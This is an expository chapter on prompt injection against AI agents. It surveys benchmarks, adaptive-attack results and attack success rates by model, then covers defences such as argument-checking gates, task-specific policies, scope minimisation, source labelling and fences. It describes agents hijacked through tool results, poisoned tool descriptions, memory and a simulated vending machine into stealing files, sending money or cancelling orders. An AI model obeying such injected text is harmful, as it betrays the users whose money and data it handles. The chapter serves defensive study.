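InjecAgent, by Zhan and colleagues, is one of two 2024 benchmarks that set the pattern for much of this testing. In each of its 1,054 cases, the agent has just used a tool for its user, such as one that fetches product reviews, and the result contains an attacker's instruction. The attack succeeds if the model then writes the tool calls the attacker wanted. The tools are simulated, so the benchmark measures only whether the model attempts the attacker's actions.

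AgentDojo, by Debenedetti and colleagues, runs agents through whole tasks in a simulated office, chat workspace, travel agency and bank. The agent's tool calls change the simulated files and accounts, and ordinary code then checks whether the agent finished the user's task and whether the attacker's goal was met. AgentDojo therefore measures what the agent does, though only inside the simulation. Checking the user's task matters because an agent that refused to do anything would resist every attack.

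Both benchmarks come with ready-made attacks, and researchers often tested new defences against those alone. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tailored an attack to each of 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Some defences targeted jailbreaks, in which the user tries to misuse the model, and the rest targeted prompt injection. The attacks ran in a loop that proposed a text, tried it on the defended system, scored the result and revised the text. The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 human participants.

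Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's own attacks, but an automated search raised this to more than 95%. For Meta SecAlign, which relies on training, the search raised the rate from 2% to 96%. The search succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the four detectors and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. On a subset of the scenarios, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while human attackers collectively succeeded in every scenario.

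Many of the successful texts did not look like attacks. Some presented the harmful action as a company rule or a step the user's task required, and others imitated the developer's instructions. A detector strict enough to catch such texts would also flag a lot of ordinary mail.

These rates are better evidence of whether a defence can be broken than of how often criminals would break it. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers large computing budgets, and the search against the detectors used each detector's confidence score, which a stranger emailing Ana could not see. The defences and models also date from 2025 or earlier. The objection to fixed tests still holds, because a defence that stops a known list of attacks may have learned to stop only those attacks.

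Nasr and colleagues also explained why training had failed, pointing to earlier research on image classifiers which showed that training against a fixed set of attacks doesn't protect against new ones. Searching for new attacks on the model during training did produce some robustness, but only against the kinds of attack used in the search.

### Training against an attacker that also learns

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) describes training of this kind on a large scale. OpenAI trained GPT-Red, a language model that attacks other models, together with a varied group of defending models. In each scenario, GPT-Red controlled part of a web page, an email, a file or a tool's output. It earned a reward for causing a genuine failure, while the defenders earned one for resisting the attack and still completing the original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks to keep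 earning rewards. OpenAI had already applied automated attackers to its browser agent in December 2025 (*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*).

OpenAI then used the finished attacker, GPT-Red, to train GPT-5.6. To test GPT-Red's strength, the company had it and human testers attack an older model, GPT-5.1, in scenarios GPT-Red had not trained on. GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of the scenarios and the humans in 13%, whereas in 2025 the humans had been the stronger attackers. One family of attacks, which imitates the model's own reasoning, succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also found that the newer model's general abilities had not suffered.

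The gains were uneven. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, in which a user tries to override the developer. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often. The model failed 3.77% of the time on OpenAI's internal tests of these indirect attacks. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, failed 0.21% of the time, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model in September.

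The direct attacks resemble the case of the employee who asks an agent for everyone's salaries, and the indirect ones resemble Ana's. The model's resistance matters more in Ana's case because switching to the user's permissions would not protect her.

These figures call for caution for two reasons. First, OpenAI measured them with automated attackers from the same programme that helped train the model, so a different kind of attacker may do better. Second, training on more attacks doesn't necessarily work better. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reported research in which training on more injections left agents easier to hijack, and warned that a large collection of attacks may be one attack repeated many times.

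### Rates in 2026

Cheaper models are much more vulnerable to injected instructions than flagship models. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) reports a test of 27 models with injections that presented an unauthorised action as necessary for the user's task. The mean attack success rate was 0.603 for the 12 cheaper models and 0.189 for the 15 flagships. An attack counted as successful if the model attempted an unauthorised call or revealed a planted secret, and the test software blocked any real effect.

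The two groups overlap, and the source gives no confidence interval for the difference. Among the flagships shown individually, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0 and GLM-5.2 scored 0.087, while two of the cheaper models, GPT-4o mini and GLM-4.5 Air, scored 1.000. Mellafe Zuvic sorted the models by cost and suitability for heavy traffic, without knowing which ones companies use in their agents. Still, a company that processes many emails has an obvious reason to choose a cheaper model, and a flagship's score won't protect that company's customers.

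The wording of the injection also made a large difference. In a separate set of paired trials, the small open model Gemma 3 12B never attempted the unauthorised action when the injection was crude, but attempted it in 57% of trials when the same action appeared to be part of the task. GLM-4.7's rate rose from 28% to 100%. These trials used one author's collection of attacks and a single exchange each, so the percentages may not carry over to other agents. The direction of the effect agrees with Nasr and colleagues' findings.

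The September 2026 system cards give much lower rates for the leading models. Both OpenAI and Anthropic used a benchmark of about 1,800 attacks, which the security company Gray Swan selected from public competitions because they worked against many models. The benchmark covers coding, tool use, and computer use, where the model operates a screen as a person would. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that an attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 0.1% of cases with one attempt, 0.7% within ten and 1.0% within 15. The rate within 15 attempts was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the other companies' models in Anthropic's comparison had rates between 24% and 53%.

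These competition attacks are a fixed set, so Anthropic also reported tests in which attackers had refined their texts against its models. The table gives the results for Fable 5.1. An attempt counts as successful if the agent followed the injected instruction in a test environment. Probes are Anthropic's detectors, which inspect tool results before the model acts on them.

| Test | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, no probes | Scenarios broken, no probes | Successful attempts, with safeguards |
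|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% |
| Browser | 10 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% (probes and a filter on tool calls) |
| Coding, earlier attacker | 200 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% |

The coding attackers had a considerable advantage because Gray Swan trained them on the same 40 scenarios it used for the test. Anthropic regards the stronger version as a stress test, not a forecast of real attacks.

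The coding figures also combine results from two models. When Fable 5.1 receives a request that looks related to hacking, a filter can pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger attacker, the filter passed on about 64% of requests, and every successful attack was on the older model. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack, but the filter had already removed the requests that looked most like hacking, so it isn't known how Fable 5.1 would have handled those. For someone deploying an agent, the relevant rate is that of whichever model ends up answering.

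The success rate of attacks on a single model can vary greatly between tests. Against Claude Opus 5, an earlier Anthropic model, 0.4% of single attempts succeeded on the Gray Swan benchmark, compared with about 91% of the stronger coding attacker's attempts. The more expensive model was not always safer. With its reasoning switched on, Claude Sonnet 5, which ranks below Opus 5 in Anthropic's range, gave way to only 19% of the coding attacker's attempts.

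### When the attacker can try again

A low rate per attempt would be enough if each attacker had only one attempt. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The probability of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the probability that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. After 300 attempts, the chance is 95%. Reducing the success rate to 0.1% lowers the chance of success within 100 attempts to about 10%, but 1,000 attempts bring it back to 63%. An attacker facing a model that is ten times as robust needs to send roughly ten times as many emails, which cost almost nothing to send.

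Real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The formula would predict about 38% for ten attempts and more than 99% for 100. Its predictions are too high because some situations are much easier to exploit than others. If half of them give way 2% of the time and the other half never do, the average is still 1%, but 100 attempts succeed in only about 43% of cases. A designer can't count on being in the safe half, though, and attackers can find the vulnerable cases by retrying.

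The formula can also underestimate the risk, because it assumes that every attempt is equally likely to succeed, while an attacker who sees what failed can improve the text. David C recommends logging failed tool calls, because they may reveal an attacker who is still practising. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the details of their target and risk detection each time they try.

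Attackers can also practise on a copy of their target. OpenAI tested GPT-Red on an AI-run vending machine in its own office, built by Andon Labs. GPT-Red first developed its attack on a close simulation of the system, where its attempts would not have appeared in the live machine's logs. It then used the attack on the live machine and got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order.

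Opus 5 withstood every attack in 129 browser scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasts this result with OpenAI's admission that the problem may never be fully solved. If those scenarios were a random sample of what attackers might do, the true failure rate could still be as high as 2.3%, at 95% confidence. In Anthropic's September test of 110 browser scenarios, attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.09% of attempts with the safeguards off and in none with them on.

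### Deceived clerks

Criminals also deceive clerks who pay bills, and companies still employ clerks. On this view, a company should ask whether a model makes fewer costly mistakes than the clerk who would otherwise do the work, rather than expect it to resist every attack. The damage from prompt injection also seems small so far. Coker (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, reported that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, still ranked prompt injection first among risks for language models, even though there had been few incidents.

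The small number of early incidents is weak reassurance. David C recounts that SQL injection was known in the 1990s but peaked around 2010, once many websites relied on databases. The comparison with clerks is a better argument, and it does answer anyone who would reject a model merely because someone can fool it. But an attacker can't rehearse on a copy of a clerk, as they might on a copy of a model. A thousand clerks are also unlikely to fall for the same sentence, whereas Anthropic warns that one email sent to a thousand inboxes could compromise every agent that summarises it. A clerk will probably remember a suspicious invoice when the next one arrives, but an agent that starts each task afresh won't unless its software keeps a record.

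Employers back up a clerk's judgement with spending limits, a second signature for large sums and a list of approved suppliers. Ordinary software can apply the same kinds of checks to a model. Mellafe Zuvic's ScopeGate, for example, compares the account number in a payment call with a list the model can't change. An account that isn't on the list fails this check no matter how many attempts are made.

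## Checking each tool call before it runs

ScopeGate is a gate, which is ordinary software outside the model that allows or refuses each tool call. Many agents have only a simpler control, the developer's choice of which tools to give the model. If Ana's assistant has no tool for deleting mail, no email can make it delete any. But it needs a payment tool to pay her bills, and it can use the same tool to pay the stranger.

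Mellafe Zuvic calls the choice of tools "capability gating", using "capability" to mean a tool the agent has, not an unforgeable reference. Ana needs per-call authorisation, which checks whether a particular call is acceptable with its specific argument values. The software that runs tools often checks a call's format as well, but this is no substitute for authorisation. A format check would reject a payment with no account number but accept one with the stranger's account number, because that number is correctly formatted.

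*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a tool call's arguments matter. For each of the 97 harmless user tasks in AgentDojo, it tested whether each defence would allow various calls the task didn't need, including those the benchmark's attacks try to cause. The results therefore count what a defence would permit, whether or not a model ever attempts it. In one task, a user asks an agent to adjust a rent payment to match a landlord's notice, which requires a tool that edits standing orders. The injected text asks the agent to use the same tool to redirect a different standing order to the attacker. A list of permitted tool names can't allow the first call and block the second.

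Across the benchmark, a list allowing only the tools each task required would have let through 99 of 609 attacks. A list that also fixed the arguments, which the researchers wrote from the benchmark's own solutions, would have let through one. Limiting the tools stops most of these attacks because most need a tool that the task doesn't. The rest are like Ana's case, where the attack uses a tool that the task also needs.

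### What three frameworks check by default

In June 2026, Mellafe Zuvic audited the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. The audit found that none of the three has a default check that compares the argument values in a model's tool call with a policy and refuses the call if they don't comply.

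LangChain and LangGraph look up the tool's name, usually check the format of the arguments, and run the tool. Developers can attach functions that observe each call, but these functions aren't guaranteed to be able to block it. LlamaIndex checks that the tool exists and passes it whatever arguments the model wrote. If the tool doesn't exist, LlamaIndex returns an ordinary "not found" result to the model and raises no security alert. Stripe's toolkit restricts which actions an agent can take and what its key can do. Within those limits, it forwards whatever amount, customer and redirect address the model chose.

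Mellafe Zuvic scripted a model output with a tool call to redirect a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. LangChain's default code made the change on a simulated payment system, and a companion test on LlamaIndex had the same result. With ScopeGate in between, the same call failed and the payout account didn't change.

The audit covers default behaviour in particular versions of public code. Developers can add the missing check themselves, and Stripe's servers may make further checks that aren't visible in that code. Mellafe Zuvic doesn't report these findings as a software vulnerability. But a developer who assumes that the toolkit authorises calls will ship an agent in which the model authorises them. In November 2026, the survey *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* still cited the audit as evidence that framework defaults lag behind research designs.

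### Ana's payment at the gate

ScopeGate makes its checks in a fixed order and refuses the call at the first failure:

1. Known tool: the policy must list the tool. A misspelled or newly discovered tool fails.
2. Permitted values: each argument that the policy restricts must have a value on that argument's list.
3. Money ceiling: the amount must be an ordinary number between zero and the limit.
4. Protection against repeats: a call that changes something must come with an idempotency key if the policy requires one. This is a unique label that lets the receiving service recognise a repeated request and avoid acting on it twice. Trusted software supplies the key, not the model.
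5. Refusal by default: only a call that passes every check goes ahead. If the gate itself hits an error, it refuses.

Suppose the policy for Ana's assistant lists the accounts of her electricity company, her landlord and her brother, and limits each payment to 200 euros.

| Check | 84 euros to the electricity company | 84 euros to the stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Known tool | Pass | Pass |
| Permitted values | Pass | Fail: account not on the list |
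| Money ceiling | Pass | Not reached |
| Protection against repeats | Pass | Not reached |
| Outcome | The bank receives the payment order | No payment |

The gate never reads the stranger's email, so the stranger can't get past it by rewording the email. The gate doesn't read the bill either, so it would also allow a payment of 84 euros to the landlord or 190 euros to the electricity company. If the electricity company really did change banks, the gate would block the correct payment until somebody updated the list.

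*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes similar gates that enforce a company's rules, such as who is eligible for a cancellation. If one of these gates crashes, the call still goes ahead, so that bugs in the gate don't block legitimate work. This may be sensible when the only concern is the agent's own mistakes, but it is dangerous against an attacker, because any input that crashes the gate also gets past it.

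### What zero failures can show

Mellafe Zuvic tested ScopeGate with 48 fixed attempts to get an unauthorised call through. They included changes of letter case, invisible characters, lookalike letters, variant tool names, strange amounts and missing idempotency keys. None worked on the final version. In an adaptive test, the model GLM-5.2 played the attacker for 40 rounds and saw the reason for each refusal. It produced 29 unauthorised calls, and ScopeGate refused them all. Nine other attempts were malformed, and two were harmless calls that ScopeGate allowed. ScopeGate also allowed all ten legitimate calls in a test for false refusals.

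As with Opus 5's clean record in 129 browser scenarios, zero failures here don't establish a rate of zero. If n independent trials produce no failures, the highest failure rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This is about 6% for the 48 fixed attempts, 10% for the 29 adaptive ones, and 26% for the ten legitimate calls. A gate that wrongly refused one legitimate payment in ten would still have about a 35% chance of allowing all ten calls.

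Even these limits assume that the trials were independent samples of what attackers might do, but one person chose the 48 attempts and the adaptive attacker built on its earlier failures. ScopeGate is also deterministic, so a tester learns nothing new by repeating a call. An attacker has to find a kind of call that the code handles wrongly, and can't repeat the same call until it happens to work, as it might against a model.

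Reading the code is therefore at least as informative as counting refusals. One of the fixed attempts had exposed a bug in an earlier prototype, which refused a payment if the amount was greater than the ceiling. Programming languages have a special value, NaN, for results that are not a number, and checking whether NaN is greater than any number gives "false", so the prototype let a payment of NaN through. The current version requires the amount to be a finite number within the range.

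The tests also count a call as unauthorised only if it breaks the policy, so they are evidence that ScopeGate enforces its list but don't test whether the list is any good. In a simulated payment service, GLM-4.5 Air and GPT-4o mini each attempted the attacker's payout in all ten of its trials, and ScopeGate blocked every attempt because the attacker's account was not on the list.

### Who writes the policy

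ScopeGate protects Ana only if injected text can't change its policy. Mellafe Zuvic therefore requires that the policy stay fixed throughout a conversation and that no part of it come from a model's output, even if the operator prepares it in advance. If the assistant could add payees to Ana's list, it might add the stranger's account and then pay it. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) calls this a "security paradox", in which outside data influences the policy that should guard against it.

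Injected text can also make a policy too strict. In *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, Noor and Jiang (2026) used a single successful injection to teach a self-updating defence an overly broad rule. The agent then completed 18 of 50 legitimate tasks, down from all 50.

A fixed list avoids both problems, but someone has to write it before the task begins. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to do whatever is on the to-do list in Alice's email. Until the agent opens the email, nobody knows which tools it will need. A list broad enough for any request would stop few attacks, while a list written for one task would block most others. Even the exact list that Sharma and colleagues wrote from AgentDojo's solutions permitted every necessary call in only 71 of the 92 tasks they could score. Some rules don't fit in a list.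 *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) cites "do not share sensitive data", where what counts as sensitive depends on the context.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that 5 of 14 policy layers in products rely on the model to follow users' rules in its prompt, rather than enforcing them with a gate. An injection can contradict those rules. The survey also found four papers on policies that change while the agent works, but no products that use such policies.

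### Rules written for each task

Progent is one attempt to fit a policy to the task without letting injected text loosen it. Before the agent fetches anything, a language model reads the user's request and the tool definitions, then writes rules about which tools the agent may call and with which arguments. Ordinary code checks every call against the rules and refuses any that no rule allows. The model can propose new rules as the agent learns more.

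Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. Progent applies a new policy P′ automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that P′ allows nothing that P didn't. A solver, a program that can settle such questions for all possible arguments at once, does the comparison. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval.

In the to-do example, the initial policy lets the agent search only for Alice's email. The email asks for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's account on the chat service Slack. Adding tools to read mail and post on Slack expands the policy, so somebody has to approve it. The agent then looks up the user's Slack name, and the model proposes a rule that allows posts only to that name. This narrows the policy, so it takes effect at once. One of the recent emails contains an injection telling the agent to forward the inbox to an outsider. If the injection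 leads the model that writes the rules to propose allowing the agent to send email, that is still an expansion, and the approver can refuse it. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objected that, in an earlier version of Progent, text in a tool result might lead the model to relax the rules. Requiring approval for expansions answers this objection.

When GPT-4o both ran the agent and wrote the rules, Progent reduced the share of attacks that achieved their goal in AgentDojo's simulation from 39.9% to 1.0%. But these tests approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The solver's comparison blocks nothing in that setting, so the 1.0% is evidence of how well the model wrote rules, not of the guarantee. Three kinds of attack on the updating step raised the success rate only slightly. When a security-conscious person reviewed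 the initial rules and each expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so such a reviewer would have little to read, but these results don't show whether people would review the requests carefully.

The guarantee is also limited because the solver doesn't check whose text prompted a change. Ana's request to pay her electricity bill doesn't specify an account, so the initial policy might allow payments to any account. If the stranger's email then led the model to propose a rule allowing only the stranger's account, Progent would apply the rule automatically because it narrows the policy, and the gate would block the genuine payment. An initial policy that allowed no payee would be safer, since adding the stranger's account would then need approval.

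Sharma and colleagues found gaps of this kind when they tested Progent with Claude Sonnet 5 writing the rules. The rules would have let through 34 of the 609 attacks. In the rent task, the rules allowed the correct new amount of 1,200, but also 0, 0.01 and 12,000. The agent completed 87.6% of harmless tasks both with and without Progent.

Noyan (2026), in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, limits the damage from a fooled policy-writer by setting a fixed ceiling on each department's permissions. Within that ceiling, a trained classifier selects the permissions that the current task needs. Another set of rules then removes dangerous combinations, such as reading the database and emailing outsiders. Noyan accepts that injected text may steer the classifier, but the agent can never get more than its department's ceiling, minus the banned combinations. This is a sound way to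 contain the circularity, although Noyan has not yet measured how many attacks it stops. It would do little for Ana because her ceiling has to include payments.

### Permissions worked out from the tools

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, keep models out of the policy by calculating it. Many online services already group their operations into scopes, named permissions such as "read mail", which a user can grant to an app without handing over a password. MiniScope takes the agent's plan and looks for the smallest set of scopes that covers it. This isn't always obvious, because 24 of the 37 operations in Google Calendar come under more than one scope. If x(v) is 1 when MiniScope selects scope v and 0 when it doesn't, the problem is to minimise

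Σ cost(v) · x(v),

while covering every call in the plan with at least one selected scope. The cost of a scope is the number of operations it allows. MiniScope then asks the user to approve any scope the agent doesn't have yet, either once, for the session or permanently.

Suppose a user asks an agent to reply to an email, and the email contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. If the agent adds the deletion to its plan, MiniScope includes permission to delete mail, because it finds the minimum permissions for the agent's plan, not for the user's request. Preventing the deletion then depends on the user, who sees an unexpected request for that permission and can refuse it.

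The calculation is still useful because models often get it wrong. When Zhu and colleagues asked models to choose the scopes, leading commercial models matched MiniScope's answer in 70% to 83% of cases, and two open models matched it in 20% to 34%. Companies also choose scopes badly. ChatGPT's connection to Gmail requested scopes covering 50 operations when 32 would have been enough. The extra operations included changing and deleting mail, although the connection offered only reading.

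However, which set is "smallest" depends on how one counts. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MiniScope uses its cost formula to choose between candidate sets and does not discuss whether the best answer is unique. The formula counts operations and ignores the harm they can do, so it assigns a higher cost to ten harmless ways of reading a calendar than to one way of deleting it.

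Zhu and colleagues say that MiniScope won't stop an attack that uses a permitted tool with different arguments. A scope that lets Ana's assistant pay the electricity company also lets it pay the stranger. They chose broad scopes because users asked to approve every payee and recipient might approve everything without reading.

### When the tool's description is the attack

Everything so far assumes that tools work as described. The model chooses tools by reading their names and descriptions, which an outsider may have written. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) demonstrated the danger with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. It used a tool that supposedly added two numbers but had hidden instructions in its description. The coding agent Cursor followed them, reading private files and passing the contents to the tool. Cursor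 asked the user to confirm the call, but it displayed a shortened version that left out the stolen data.

In another experiment, a malicious tool's description changed how the agent used a trustworthy email tool. The agent sent every message to the attacker, even though the user had named another recipient, and the malicious tool never had to run. A tool's provider can also change its description after the user approves it. Invariant Labs recommends recording a fingerprint of each approved description and checking that the current description still matches it before the agent uses the tool.

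Simon Willison, who writes about software and AI, connected attacks in tool descriptions to the confused deputy problem. These attacks need their own tests. *MCPTox* (2025) found that attacks written for tool results worked much less often when the researchers moved them into tool descriptions. A good score on ordinary injection tests is therefore weak evidence that an agent can resist attacks written for descriptions.

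A gate with a list of permitted recipients would have stopped the redirected emails. It might not have stopped the theft of the files, which left through a free-text argument. ScopeGate checks only the arguments that its policy restricts, and a policy can't list every acceptable value for a free-text argument.

Misleading tool descriptions can also corrupt a policy that a model writes. Progent's model reads the tool definitions together with the user's request, and Shi and colleagues treat both as trustworthy. On ASB, a second benchmark, 3.9% of attacks got past Progent, mostly by using tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. In *ToolFence* (2026), a similar system, the policy-writing model reads only tool definitions that the operator controls.

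### A separate owner for each field

In *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026) propose dividing a permission into fields and letting only one source fill each field. In their system, IntentCap, the user's request supplies the goal, the chosen files, the destinations and any approvals. Workflow instructions supply the steps, tool definitions supply the form of the call, and tool results supply observed values. A model combines these into a "lease", a short-lived permission for a specific operation. Ordinary code then checks that each field came from its assigned source and that the lease is no broader than what the user authorised.

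In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and report the results in a named code repository. Hidden text in one PDF names an attacker's repository instead. The checker requires the repository's name to match a specific passage in the user's request, so it refuses the call to the attacker's repository. Text from the PDF can appear in the spreadsheets and the body of the report, but it can't authorise a destination, and neither can a tool's description. The same rule blocks the call if the agent accidentally uses a table heading as the repository's name.

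Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-related events from four benchmarks, and the checker accepted no unsafe ones. When they merged the four sources into one, it wrongly accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have refused, or 94%. This is good evidence that the checker refuses unsafe events because the sources are kept separate. It is weaker evidence that IntentCap can withstand attackers, because the events came from existing benchmarks and weren't designed to defeat it. Zheng and colleagues have not yet tested adaptive attacks on the labels and leases, or measured how often attacks succeed against a complete agent.

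Ana's request is harder than the one about the PDFs because she never typed an account number. If the destination can come only from her, IntentCap has to refuse payment to both the real biller's account and the stranger's, unless she picks the payee herself. *ToolFence* is more flexible. Before the agent reads any untrusted text, a model sets a rule for how the agent may fill each argument. The rule can fix the value in advance, require it to come from a specific field in a specific tool's results, or, if the argument isn't sensitive, leave the choice to the agent. For Ana, the rule could be that the account number must come from an email returned by the mail search. This would exclude a number from a web page, but not one from the stranger's email, which the same search returns. To exclude that number too, the gate has to check who sent the email each account number came from.

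## Tracking where the contents of a call came from

A gate needs a record of where an account number came from to distinguish the electricity company's number from the stranger's. In an ordinary program, labels can follow values as they are copied. Carrying those labels through a language model is hard, because everything in its input can affect every token it produces. The account number in a payment call may have come from the bill or from the stranger's email, and the output doesn't show which.

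### One email marks everything after it

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a Microsoft system that labels data as trusted (T) or untrusted (U). Since nobody can reliably trace influence through a model, its basic rule assumes the worst. If the model has read messages m₁ to mₙ, then

label(output) = label(m₁) ⊔ … ⊔ label(mₙ),

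where ⊔ gives U if any of the labels is U. A tool call with real consequences goes ahead only if its label is T.

No untrusted text can influence such a call unnoticed, but the rule blocks a lot of legitimate work. Ana's assistant has to read her mail to find the bill. After that, every call it writes is labelled U, so the policy blocks the payment to the electricity company as well as the one to the stranger.

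Labels for secrets spread in the same way, a problem known as label creep. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated it in groups of cooperating agents, where any agent that received secret material kept the "secret" label permanently. In tasks with 20 tool calls, four of which introduced secrets, the share of calls marked secret was about 5 percentage points higher when messages went through a central orchestrator than when agents communicated directly. Using more agents and confining the sensitive tools to a few of them reduced the spread. No arrangement prevented it, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems also need a controlled way to relax labels. Their simulation contained no language model and counted marked calls, not failed tasks, so it doesn't measure how much work the labels would block.

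A more precise tracker would estimate which parts of the input influenced an output. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) compares one tracker, NeuroTaint, with FIDES. In 140 scenarios where nothing had passed from the source to the action, FIDES raised 94 false alarms and NeuroTaint raised one. But in 14 other harmless scenarios, which involved several sources or overlapping topics, NeuroTaint raised false alarms in all 14 and FIDES in nine. Ana's mail poses the same difficulty because the bill and the stranger's message are both about electricity payments.

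Designers can avoid relying on such estimates by taking authority away from a model once it reads untrusted text, or by keeping that text away from the model that plans the actions.

### Taking authority away

David C's article for the National Cyber Security Centre quotes a rule for the first approach, that when a model processes text from a party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, after reading the stranger's email, Ana's assistant could do only what the stranger can, which is send her mail. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar principle, that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger any consequential action.

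Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, defined a gate of this kind mathematically and proved what it can guarantee. The gate, called a capability monitor, keeps a set H of the tools the agent may currently use, and allows a call only if its tool is in H. When the agent reads untrusted text, the monitor removes a fixed set of tools R:

H ← H \ R.

If R includes every tool an injection could call, Dongol calls this removal a fence.

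Proving that a fence works requires a definition of "works". One could demand that nothing an outsider receives should depend on the user's private data, but this would rule out an assistant that answers meeting requests with the user's calendar. Dongol instead compares the real agent with an imaginary reference agent, which follows the same plan under the same monitor but has a model that never obeys untrusted text. Let D(X) be the set of pairs of possible private data that an outsider could tell apart by sending some text to agent X and observing the response. The real agent is relatively secure if

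D(real) ⊆ D(reference).

Suppose an outsider injects the instruction "send your calendar" and gets the calendar. This is acceptable under the definition, because the outsider could have got the calendar by requesting a meeting. If the injection also obtains a password-reset code, the agent fails to meet the definition, because no meeting request would have revealed the code.

Dongol used the proof checker Isabelle to prove that a fence makes every plan relatively secure, however likely the model is to follow injected instructions. The theorem assumes that each injection causes a single call to a fenced tool, that the monitor never restores access to those tools, and that whether the model follows an injection doesn't depend on the private data or the monitor's answers. It covers outsiders who see the content and order of the messages they receive. An outsider who can also see refusals or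 measure timing may learn more.

The fence has to take effect no later than the first untrusted read. If an agent reads an email, then a secret, and then gives up its sending tool, a call injected by the email can send the secret before the tool is gone. If the agent gives up the tool between the two reads, it could still send private data already in its memory after reading the email and before losing the tool.

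An assistant that handles one email after another needs its tools restored for each new email. Dongol shows that restoring them is unsafe while the old email is still in the model's context, but safe at the start of a fresh session if some further conditions hold. A new session isn't fresh if it loads memory that an earlier attack has changed. In SpAIware, a reported attack on ChatGPT, a web page made the model save an instruction to its long-term memory, which then loaded into every later conversation. The remedy in Dongol's model is to treat loading the memory as another untrusted read.

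The definition can be too permissive. Suppose the reference agent lets an outsider guess a secret and says whether the guess is right. The outsider could distinguish any two possible secrets by guessing one of them, so the definition also allows an injection that reveals the whole secret. Dongol gives a stricter version that rejects this case, and fences satisfy it too.

The theorem is about leaks, so it doesn't cover an injection that only moves Ana's money. A fence around the payment tool would still stop the payment to the stranger, but it would also stop the assistant from paying any bill it had to read first. Relative security doesn't measure this loss, because the reference agent runs under the same monitor and can't pay either, so even a monitor that refuses everything passes the test. Fences are therefore best for tasks such as summarising an inbox, where the agent has nothing consequential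 left to do after reading.

### Keeping the text away from the planner

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, lets an agent act on untrusted text without showing that text to the model that chooses the actions. It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to divide the work between two models, and works roughly as follows:

1. A planning model reads the user's request, but no untrusted text, and writes a program for the task.
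2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes its tool calls.
3. When the program needs a detail from untrusted text, the interpreter asks a separate reading model, which has no tools and must answer in a fixed format.
4. The interpreter stores the answer with a label based on its sources.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels of the arguments against a policy.

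For Ana's request, the program might be:

```
mail   = search_mail("electricity bill")
payee  = read(mail, "account number to pay")
amount = read(mail, "amount due")
pay(payee, amount)
```

The stranger's email can't add a second payment or forward Ana's mail, because the planning model finished the program before the interpreter fetched any email. But it can still make the reading model return the wrong account number. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe the same limit with an agent that emails the day's schedule to the user's boss. An injection in the calendar can change the body of that email but not who receives it. In Ana's case, an injection can change who receives the money, because it can change the account number.

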